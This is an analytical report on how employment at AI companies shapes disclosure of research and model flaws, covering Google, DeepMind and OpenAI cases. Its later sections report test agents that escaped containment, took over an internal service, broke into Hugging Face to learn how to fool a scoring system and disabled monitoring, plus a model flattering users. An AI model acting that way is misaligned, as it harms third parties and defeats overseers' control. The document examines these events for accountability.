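Gebru made a conditional offer to leave, and Google chose the date. Google has always said that she resigned, and she has always said that Google fired her. Vice reported that, under California law, an employee who offers to leave on a later date but is dismissed immediately has been fired.

### Google's case against the paper

Dean told staff that the authors had given one day's notice instead of two weeks and had submitted the paper without waiting for feedback. He said the paper ignored newer research that had made language models more efficient and less biased. He also pointed out that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her colleagues. According to Dastin and Dave, he complained at a staff meeting in February 2021 that the paper cited environmental data that was wrong by almost a factor of a hundred. Gebru defended the citation.

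Dean's objection to the data had merit. The published paper still repeated an outside estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google researchers including Dean later calculated that this was 88 times too high, and a careful reviewer should want to correct an estimate that far off.

The complaint that Gebru gave less than two weeks' notice is weaker. Google employees who supported her found in the company's review data that 41% of approvals came after the deadline for the paper under review, so managers were apparently not holding other authors to the two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports his remark and counts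 128 references in the draft of Gebru's paper. There was also time to correct mistakes, because the conference did not need the final version for more than a month, according to the employees' letter, quoted in VentureBeat (2020).

A wrong figure in one section is a good reason to demand a correction, but not a withdrawal. Google's aim is clearer from the alternative it offered, which was to take the Google names off the paper. That would not have corrected any figure, but it would have kept the company from seeming to endorse the criticism. The aim was to protect Google's reputation rather than to control quality, which may be legitimate, since readers do treat a paper by Google staff as carrying some of Google's authority.

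Simonite could not clearly determine who decided to stop the paper, or why. Other Google researchers told him that authors could usually work through managers' objections. Google said managers had held back the details partly because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. She had also clashed with managers over diversity for two years, and some colleagues found her hard to work with. The paper may have been only part of the reason for her exit.

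"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 anyway, after the conference's own reviewers had accepted it. According to the acknowledgments, it had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names at their employer's request. Four names appear, including the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender, who had tenure, published under her own name the same arguments that her coauthors at Google could not openly sign. This is close to an ideal comparison between an employee and somebody with the same knowledge but no such employer, except that the paper was a survey of public research. Readers lost the open support of several Google experts, but little or no information about Google's products. They lost more from the quiet edits to the recommendation and translation papers, though nobody lost a job over them.

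### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell had told Reuters in December 2020 that blocking research on grounds other than proper peer review would amount to "a serious problem of censorship". Google suspended her in January and fired her on February 19. According to Simonite's sources, she had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents out of the company. Mitchell replied that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about the firing of Gebru.

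Margaret Mitchell's case is weaker evidence about publication review than people often assume, because most employers would punish anyone who copied files out of the company. Her firing would count as retaliation if Google had forgiven the same conduct in someone less critical, but no public evidence settles whether it had. Colleagues at Google could still have drawn a lesson from seeing that both leaders of the Ethical AI team had objected to how the company treated research and that both were gone within three months of each other.

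Google then changed the process. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review was confusing and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify it. Staff began testing a questionnaire to sort projects by risk, and executives said that most papers would need no extra vetting. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) said that the company had made its reviews more consistent and transparent. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The rules therefore probably became clearer but no less strict, and the people with the most to lose from an unflattering result gained a more regular say in the review.

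### The chip-design rebuttal

Google soon had a dispute with a researcher who challenged the company's own scientific claims. In June 2021 a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in Nature that their AI system could lay out the components of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, wrote a rebuttal with several colleagues, arguing that the comparisons were unfair and that older, simpler software did as well or better. Google refused to let them publish it and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022.

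Google said that it had investigated the rebuttal's technical claims, that the rebuttal did not meet its standards, and that it had fired Chatterjee for cause. Goldie accused him of a long campaign of misinformation against her and Mirhoseini. Chatterjee sued for wrongful dismissal, alleging that Google had punished him for objecting to misleading claims about its technology.

A draft of the rebuttal leaked. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego published their own assessment, in which conventional methods often beat Google's. The Google team replied that the San Diego group had skipped an essential training step and used too little computing power. Nature investigated the original paper and in 2024 let it stand with an addendum.

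This looks more like a real scientific dispute than the argument over "Stochastic Parrots", and Google's reviewers may have believed the rebuttal was wrong. But they were also judging an attack on one of their employer's most prominent results. If both papers had gone to outside referees, nobody would have had to rely on Google's judgment of which was better. The San Diego group could test the claims because Google had released some of its code, so employment seems to have delayed the criticism here by about a year without stopping it.

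### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

By 2025, competition had become the main reason for holding papers back. In April the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which now does most of Google's advanced AI research, had made publishing harder. It cited seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), some papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and authors needed several approvals.

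An embargo of this kind mostly protects methods. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to delay publishing a new training method that rivals could copy, and the delay doesn't hide flaws in existing products from the public. But researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than competitors', and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing an unfavourable comparison would reveal almost nothing that rivals could copy, but would give customers a reason to buy something else.

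It is odd that the research on OpenAI was held back, since Google would seem to gain from publishing it. The Financial Times reported one explanation, that publishing would have looked hostile. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company did not block research on security holes and regularly published it after giving the affected company time to fix them. These accounts conflict, and we can't tell which is right without the unpublished papers.

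Strict review may make it harder for a company to keep its researchers. Zeki, a firm that tracks scientific talent, found that DeepMind was losing more researchers to rivals while it tightened its rules, and suggested that the rules had made it less attractive to them, according to Fortune (2026). In principle, that could push companies to let their staff publish more. But rivals were also offering money and influence, and 60% of the people who left in the latest year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also review research before it is published.

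### Economists at OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist who had studied how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that his team was torn between real research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to a Wired investigation cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the team had left. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that four people told Wired OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings on the economic harm AI might do. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had already found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

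Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI released AI as well as researching it, so people expected it to take responsibility for the results, and that it should both publish on problems and build solutions. A spokesman denied that OpenAI was suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist.

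Kwon's view is a reasonable way to run a company, but it would be a worrying rule for reviewing papers, because a finding can be true and useful years before anyone has a solution. Another worry is that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a specialist in damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. But no account of the dispute identifies a paper that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot check whether the withheld work was any good. Job losses are also an effect of AI products rather than a flaw in them, so a company might treat a paper on its model's failure rate differently.

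OpenAI has since published on the subject it was supposedly avoiding. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they faced automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. OpenAI published it under the heading of Global Affairs and argues in one section that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern". That may well be correct, and it is also what an advocate for the company would want to emphasise.

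OpenAI's October 2026 data release, *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work*, is better evidence of openness. It gave outside researchers figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which they can match with other economic data. OpenAI chose which figures to release, but it does not review what others conclude from them.

### Quality control or suppression?

Defenders of these companies can fairly reply that most employers vet what their staff publish, and that a paper wrongly calling a product dangerous can frighten users away from something that works. The employer's name makes the claim more credible, and the employer has to answer for it. Google was also far from silencing all its critics. Dean said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. On this view, a few authors' anger is weak evidence against the companies, because authors are often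 angry when their papers are rejected.

These reasons justify reviewing papers before publication, but they don't justify every ground for refusal. When a paper is accurate, the reputational check is the hardest to defend. Conferences and journals also check scientific quality, using their own referees, who have no product to protect but do miss problems, such as the carbon figure in "Stochastic Parrots".

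Several kinds of evidence could distinguish quality control from suppression. A reviewer concerned with quality should be able to put objections in writing, let the authors answer them and accept a corrected version. The edits should make the paper more accurate, and should remove true findings only if they would reveal secrets or help attackers. The company should also apply the same standard to papers that are favorable to it.

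The edits to the paper on leaked training data come closest to proving suppression. If Carlini described them correctly, lawyers removed a finding that Google never publicly called false and replaced alarming words with milder ones that were no more precise. The evidence from the recommendation paper is nearly as strong. "Stochastic Parrots" did not get a fair chance at revision, but Google's complaint about its quality was partly right. The chip-design case remains unclear because the science is still unclear. The public has no drafts or reviewers' comments from DeepMind or OpenAI to examine.

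Nobody outside a company has data comparing how it treats papers that flatter its products and papers that do not. Suppose independent referees, who did not know the company's decisions, chose 100 sound papers of each kind. If the company had refused 3 of the flattering papers and 15 of the others, quality could hardly explain the gap. A company could commission such a study from its own records. Google's employees did something similar on a small scale when they looked up how many approvals came late.

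Even that study would miss the papers that researchers never wrote. In a hypothetical case, a company receives 100 sound but unflattering papers and refuses 15, while its researchers drop another 50 such results because they expect a refusal. The company has refused 15% of the unflattering papers it received, but the public is missing 65 of 150 results, or 43%. A low refusal rate may therefore only mean that staff have learned what not to submit.

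## How pressure to ship affects what is found and reported

Release deadlines affect disclosure before staff have written a paper for the company to review, while they are still testing a model and deciding whom to tell about its faults. AI companies compete to release first, and the final safety tests come near the end of the schedule, so testers tend to lose time when earlier work runs late.

A deadline can keep a weakness from the public in three ways:

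- Staff never find it, because they have too little time to test.
- Staff find it but do not write it up before the launch, or at all.
- Staff report it to managers, who release the product anyway and do not tell the public.

If staff never find a flaw, they cannot be accused of failing to disclose it. The public is no safer, but the remedy is more testing rather than more freedom for employees to speak. In the other two cases, someone at the company knows about the flaw and the public does not.

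Pressure to ship could explain why the invented company's system card lists a 2% failure rate when the true rate is 6%. With a week less before the launch, the researcher might never have rerun the test. The researcher might instead have found the 6% rate after the card was finished, then moved on to the next model. Or the head of testing might have seen the figure and decided that reporting it could wait.

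Staff who had too little time to test usually know it, however, and they could disclose that even if they found nothing else.

### Google's Bard

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had first asked about 80,000 employees to try Bard, according to Futurism. One called it a "pathological liar", and others found that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving. In February an employee wrote to an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 colleagues saw the message, and many agreed.

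The next month, a risk evaluation inside Google found that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, overruled it, according to Digital Trends. Bloomberg broke the story on April 19, relying on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the risks on to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Others at Google thought the safety checks worked well and that Bard was safer than other chatbots, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*.

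This is a clear case of managers overruling staff who had reported a weakness. Thousands of people had read the warning, but the public saw it only through a leak, about a month after the launch. The delay probably did little harm as far as false answers were concerned, because anyone could spot them and Google had labelled Bard an experiment that could be wrong. But users could not have discovered for themselves that the company's own reviewers had judged it unready. Knowing this would have helped them judge how seriously to take the label.

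### A week to test GPT-4o

In the spring of 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol, meant to prevent catastrophic harm, so that the company could launch GPT-4o in May, according to three people who spoke to the Washington Post. They stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. One of them said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The invitations went out before the tests began.

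The testers had one week. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Another source told reporters, "We basically failed at the process", according to Windows Central. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners on safety.

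None of these people named a dangerous capability that the tests had missed, so although testing was short, the case doesn't show that it let anything through. Staff knew in May how little time they had for testing, but the public learned of it in July, from people who were afraid for their jobs. The deadline created this weakness, and employment helps to explain why it took two months to become public.

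### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week for safety evaluations, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

A simple calculation shows how a flaw can escape a short test. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in answer to one in every 1,000 requests of some kind. The chance that testers see this at least once in *n* attempts is

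1 − 0.999^*n*

If a product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each attempt, a team that makes 100 attempts a day has a 95% chance of seeing the failure in 30 days, but only a 26% chance in three days. If the team doesn't see it, it can honestly report that it found no problem.

OpenAI said in its defence that it had become more efficient, partly by automating its tests. This is convincing for failures like the one in the example, because a computer can make 3,000 attempts in minutes, but less so for capabilities that appear only after a skilled person spends weeks learning how to draw them out, as may have happened with GPT-4.

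The story came out a few days before OpenAI released o3. Employees can therefore warn the public before a release, even about a process that outsiders cannot observe. But these employees spoke anonymously to a newspaper, and readers had no test results to examine.

### Models without system cards

Even when staff finish their tests, a company may release a model before it publishes the results. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 and published its system card on August 8. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

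A late model card does not prove that anyone was hiding a bad result. Google described its early release as experimental, and a model that is no more capable than its predecessor may need less documentation. But people were using these models in the meantime, and the employees who had run the tests could not disclose the results themselves, because unpublished results are confidential. Published results may also be unreliable. Yann LeCun said after leaving Meta that it had fudged Llama 4's benchmark scores a little, and Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, has also spoken about cutting corners.

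A missing model card is worse than a late one because outsiders cannot tell whether the company ran the tests and disliked the results, ran them and had no time to write them up, or never ran them.

OpenAI has also explained a mistake quickly. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in a way that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 and within days published an account of why it had not caught the problem before launch. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched the update because other tests and users' reactions looked good. OpenAI called this the wrong decision. Managers had overruled testers, much as at Google, but this time the company disclosed it. Users had already complained widely online about the flattery, so OpenAI had little left to hide.

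### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could attack computer systems, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to do so. About 700 of them took part. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

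OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that accompanied it give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Events at OpenAI | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| June 27 | Responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Nothing |
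| July 5–7 | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service; the company adds protections and resumes testing | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI does not notice | Nothing |
| July 16 | OpenAI does not yet know that it is involved | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Nothing more |
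| July 21 | OpenAI publishes preliminary findings | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report | The earlier warning signs, among other details |

OpenAI acted quickly, telling the public within a day of learning that its agents were responsible. But staying silent would have been hard, because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had come out five days earlier, and Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI system in their evidence.

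The earlier events are more troubling. By July 5 OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its own research infrastructure. It told the maker of the affected software the next day, but did not tell the public until after the Hugging Face break-in. It is impossible to say whether OpenAI would ever have told the public if the break-in had not happened.

Information also failed to spread within the company. OpenAI says in the technical report that the leaders responsible for responding in early July did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although a team had seen some of the activity in late May. This resembles a case in which staff find a weakness but do not write it up. OpenAI blames its own procedures and has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

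It is unclear whether pressure to ship contributed. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so that model had no launch date to meet. The company restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after finding the takeover, which suggests some hurry, but staff may have thought they had fixed the problem. Nothing published so far shows an employee asking to stop the tests and a manager refusing because of the schedule.

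OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. Publishing early meant publishing a partly mistaken explanation, but that seems worth it to inform people quickly.

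Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted gaps in the final account. OpenAI published 37 pages but left out the instructions it had given the agents. METR and Redwood wrote 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to review only July 7 to July 13, which was after the three occasions on which its staff had seen signs of trouble. The public has to rely on OpenAI to learn what its employees knew and whom they told.

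### California's allegations

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading, and that the company broke its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. No court has ruled on these allegations.

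Bonta's most specific allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. He also alleges that the company refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

The two figures may not count the same kind of event, but if they do, the public had heard about roughly a third of these events. Some of the others could have been trivial, or so recent that OpenAI was still investigating them. But only OpenAI can show this, and it could do so by publishing a dated list with a one-line description of each event.

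OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. He pointed to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. The reports are evidence of openness about one incident, but they do not explain the difference between 80 and 27.

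The claim about culture will be harder to prove than the claim about numbers. A company might miss a series of warnings because it valued speed over safety, but also because its staff were overworked or had never seen agents behave like this. Internal messages could show which explanation is right. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports a further allegation, also unproven, by Florida's attorney general that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings.

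### Does it pay to hide a flaw?

Many people would expect competition to solve much of this problem. Rivals test each other's products, customers can leave, and courts and regulators can punish a company that conceals a danger. A company that finds and publishes its own flaws can fix them cheaply and keep its customers' trust. On this view, managers have good reason to listen to their testers, and employees rarely need to bypass management.

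The argument works under certain conditions, which a little arithmetic makes clearer. Let *C* be the cost of disclosing a flaw now, including any delay to the launch. Let *H* be the cost if the company hides the flaw and outsiders discover it, and let *p* be the chance that they do. Disclosure is the cheaper choice if

*C* < *p* × *H*

Dyck and colleagues estimated that one in three corporate frauds is discovered. If hidden flaws were discovered at the same rate, and disclosing one would cost $30 million, a purely selfish company would disclose it only if getting caught hiding it would cost more than $90 million. That loss would also have to affect the people who decide on the launch, and a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's release may have changed jobs by the time anyone sues.

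Outsiders were likely to discover some of the weaknesses in these cases. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery at once, and Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken in. In February 2023, before Bard's release, a Google advertisement showed it making a false statement about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day as investors reacted. Despite this loss, Google launched Bard the next month without waiting for its reviewers' approval.

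It is less clear that hiding a flaw harms a company more than admitting it. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on August 3, less than two weeks after the company said it was responsible, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. Boone reports that Bonta's suit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. When four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quoted the companies' own warnings about catastrophic risk. A lawyer advising a company on what to publish would notice that its disclosures can be used against it.

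The penalties for concealment might also be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be about $265,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court instead counted every customer who relied on a false assurance. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations.

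OpenAI's behaviour after the incident is the best evidence for the optimistic view. It paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to safety work, at what it called significant cost. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026) and may have wanted to reassure investors. Outside pressure can evidently slow a company down once a failure is public.

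The market does much less to expose testing failures that outsiders cannot see. The public learned about Bard's overruled risk review, GPT-4o's single week of tests and the later cuts in testing time because employees talked to reporters. The market therefore cannot make up for employees' silence about such failures. If OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 made their colleagues more cautious, it also made these failures safer to hide.

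## What happened to employees who spoke while still employed

A dismissal can frighten a whole department if employees think a colleague was fired for speaking up, but it should frighten them much less if they think the colleague broke a rule they have no wish to break. The actual reason is often hard to establish because the employer holds most of the evidence and the former employee has a grievance.

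### Telling retaliation from rule enforcement

Suppose the researcher who found the 6% failure rate tells someone at METR about it, and a week later the company dismisses the researcher for mishandling information. Investigators would usually look at the timing of the dismissal, whether the company punished other people for the same act, how specific its stated reason is, and what documents from the time show.

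The timing looks bad for the company. But coincidences are common when many people speak up, and an employee who expects to lose the job anyway may decide to complain beforehand. Suppose a company dismisses 2% of its staff for misconduct every year and pays no attention to their opinions. The chance that it dismisses at least one of ten outspoken employees within a year is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

With 100 outspoken employees, the chance is 87%. A gap of one week is harder to explain as coincidence than a gap of one year, but timing alone can't prove retaliation.

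Comparing the researcher with colleagues is more informative. If three of them had sent METR similar results and kept their jobs, the company would need to explain why it dismissed only this researcher. A company can also enforce a rule evenly against everyone it catches while choosing unfairly whom to investigate. Suppose 40 of its 200 employees have broken a rule about messaging apps, and the company inspects only the phones of its ten loudest critics. If it finds two offenders and dismisses both, it has punished everyone it caught, but the other 38 were never at risk of being caught.

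A specific reason for a dismissal helps because the employee can dispute a claim like "You sent this file to that person on June 3, against section 4 of the policy", while nobody can refute "breach of trust". Companies have decent reasons to be vague in public, such as protecting a former employee's privacy, avoiding a libel suit and protecting the secret itself, but these hardly apply when a company explains a dismissal to the person it dismissed.

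Documents are the best evidence, particularly a policy written before the act or messages in which managers discussed what to do. Outsiders rarely see these documents unless somebody sues.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had each worked on AI safety for years before OpenAI dismissed them. According to Korbak and colleagues, Korbak came from Anthropic and helped write OpenAI's safety strategy. Balesni was a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research and tested OpenAI's models for misalignment. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and then co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Before joining OpenAI, the three started a position paper, with contributors from several companies, on monitoring AI models by reading their written reasoning.

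Korbak and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had asked METR to examine the incident independently and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. His job therefore included telling outsiders things the public did not know.

The trouble seems to have begun on September 1, when The Information, a technology publication, ran an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that Astra's design reportedly improved its performance while making its reasoning steps less visible to humans. Such a design could be a trade secret because it is valuable to rivals, but it is also a weakness because it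 makes the model harder to supervise. An employee could hardly explain the weakness fully without revealing some of the secret.

OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find its source. In September its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had investigated the break-in with METR. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Greenblatt. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and they deny being The Information's source.

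OpenAI dismissed them on October 1. Together, Forlini's article, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) show that the company gave different reasons to different audiences.

| Audience | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Korbak, by his account | The way he communicated with METR |
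| Balesni, by his account | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
| Wang, by her account | Accessing an executive's email |
| The press, on October 1 | Breaking policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" |
| Reporters, around October 9 | A pattern of violations that went beyond work with an outside evaluator |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Nobody gave him the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni took the remark about outside organisations to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She said that when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did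 not.

On October 8 the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and let staff talk openly with independent researchers. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors much less access. According to ABC News, the letter also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

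OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

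### How well OpenAI's explanation holds up

The timing fits a leak investigation fairly well. The article came out on September 1, OpenAI examined phones that month, and the dismissals followed on October 1. OpenAI could also have been punishing people for helping METR and Redwood with their report on the Hugging Face incident, which was published about a month before the dismissals. That would be odd, because OpenAI had invited the report, and Sam Altman had said on September 12 that the company would expand outside evaluators' access, but large companies do sometimes act inconsistently.

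Comparing the three with their colleagues is much harder. OpenAI has not said how many other employees talk to outside researchers on Signal, or whose phones it asked to see. Disappearing messages are useful to leakers, but also to anyone who doesn't want old conversations kept on their phone. According to Free Press Journal, The Wall Street Journal said the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep AI systems' workings visible and open to outside scrutiny. A manager might have singled them out in retaliation for that, or an investigator acting in good faith might have started with them because they were experts on the subject of the leaked article. The same difficulty will probably recur, since people who know a lot about a weakness tend to be the ones who complain about it.

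In OpenAI's favour, there is no report of the company dismissing anyone for signing the Pacing the Frontier petition. The petition took up "pacing", Wang's term for slowing the development of advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. If 2% of employees were dismissed for ordinary misconduct each year, a rate invented for illustration, about eight of the 394 signatories at OpenAI would lose their jobs within a year. A few dismissals among them would therefore not show that the company was punishing people for signing.

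The dismissals also came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which gave the company a reason to worry about its secrets. After such an incident, a company may enforce its information rules more strictly against everyone. That would not be retaliation, even if it were unfair to people who had relied on looser enforcement in the past.

OpenAI's case is weakest on specifics. Its reasons are consistent, because reading an executive's email and telling outsiders too much could both count as mishandling information. The October 1 statement mentioned "accessing" information, which fits what the company told Wang. But Korbak says he was not told what he had said to METR, or when. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with its specific concerns and predicted that it would not. Balesni's privacy cannot be a reason to withhold the details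 from Balesni. The charge against Wang is the most concrete, and her reply explains why she still had access to the inbox. It is not publicly known whether she used that access after the recruiting work ended, and if so, why.

Hardly any documents are public. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the three researchers say it was still writing the relevant ones. The company could largely settle this by publishing the policies with their dates, which need not reveal anything about its models. METR presumably has its own record of what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment on the dismissals. If any Signal messages have disappeared, neither side can use them to show whether someone leaked information or the chats were harmless.

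The public evidence tentatively suggests that OpenAI more likely dismissed the employees because of a leak investigation than because of their opinions. Retaliation may also have played a part, because OpenAI may have treated as misconduct some conversations that it would have overlooked in less troublesome staff.

### An outside evaluator is not the public

The argument is mainly about what the three told METR and Greenblatt. OpenAI has not publicly shown that any of them told the public about a weakness while working there, and they deny making the one such disclosure that it reportedly investigated. Their case is therefore only indirect evidence about whether employment stops public disclosure.

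The indirect effect could still be large. METR's report with Redwood corrected OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators learn a good deal from employees who answer questions frankly. If those employees become more guarded, the public will eventually get less informative reports without knowing what is missing.

For a researcher with $3 million in unvested equity, even a 2% chance of being dismissed over a frank message to METR means an expected loss of $60,000. Few people would pay that to answer an evaluator's question more fully than they had to. With a clear written rule, even one that permitted very little, the risk of sending a permitted message would be close to zero. Unclear enforcement can therefore keep employees from saying things that the company would have been happy for them to say.

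Wang wrote that OpenAI's message to its staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI would say that its staff have nothing to fear if they handle information properly. Nobody has published a measure of how the dismissals affected the colleagues who stayed. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff, run by an outsider, would help. METR could also notice whether employees had become slower or more cautious in answering its questions.

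### The letter from Congress

On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the three dismissed employees, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers." They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies.

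These are sensible questions, and honest answers would supply much of the missing evidence about how the company treats other staff. But a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a reply, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one. The lawmakers also overstated the evidence when they wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for sharing information with an outside group, since both sides dispute some version of that claim.

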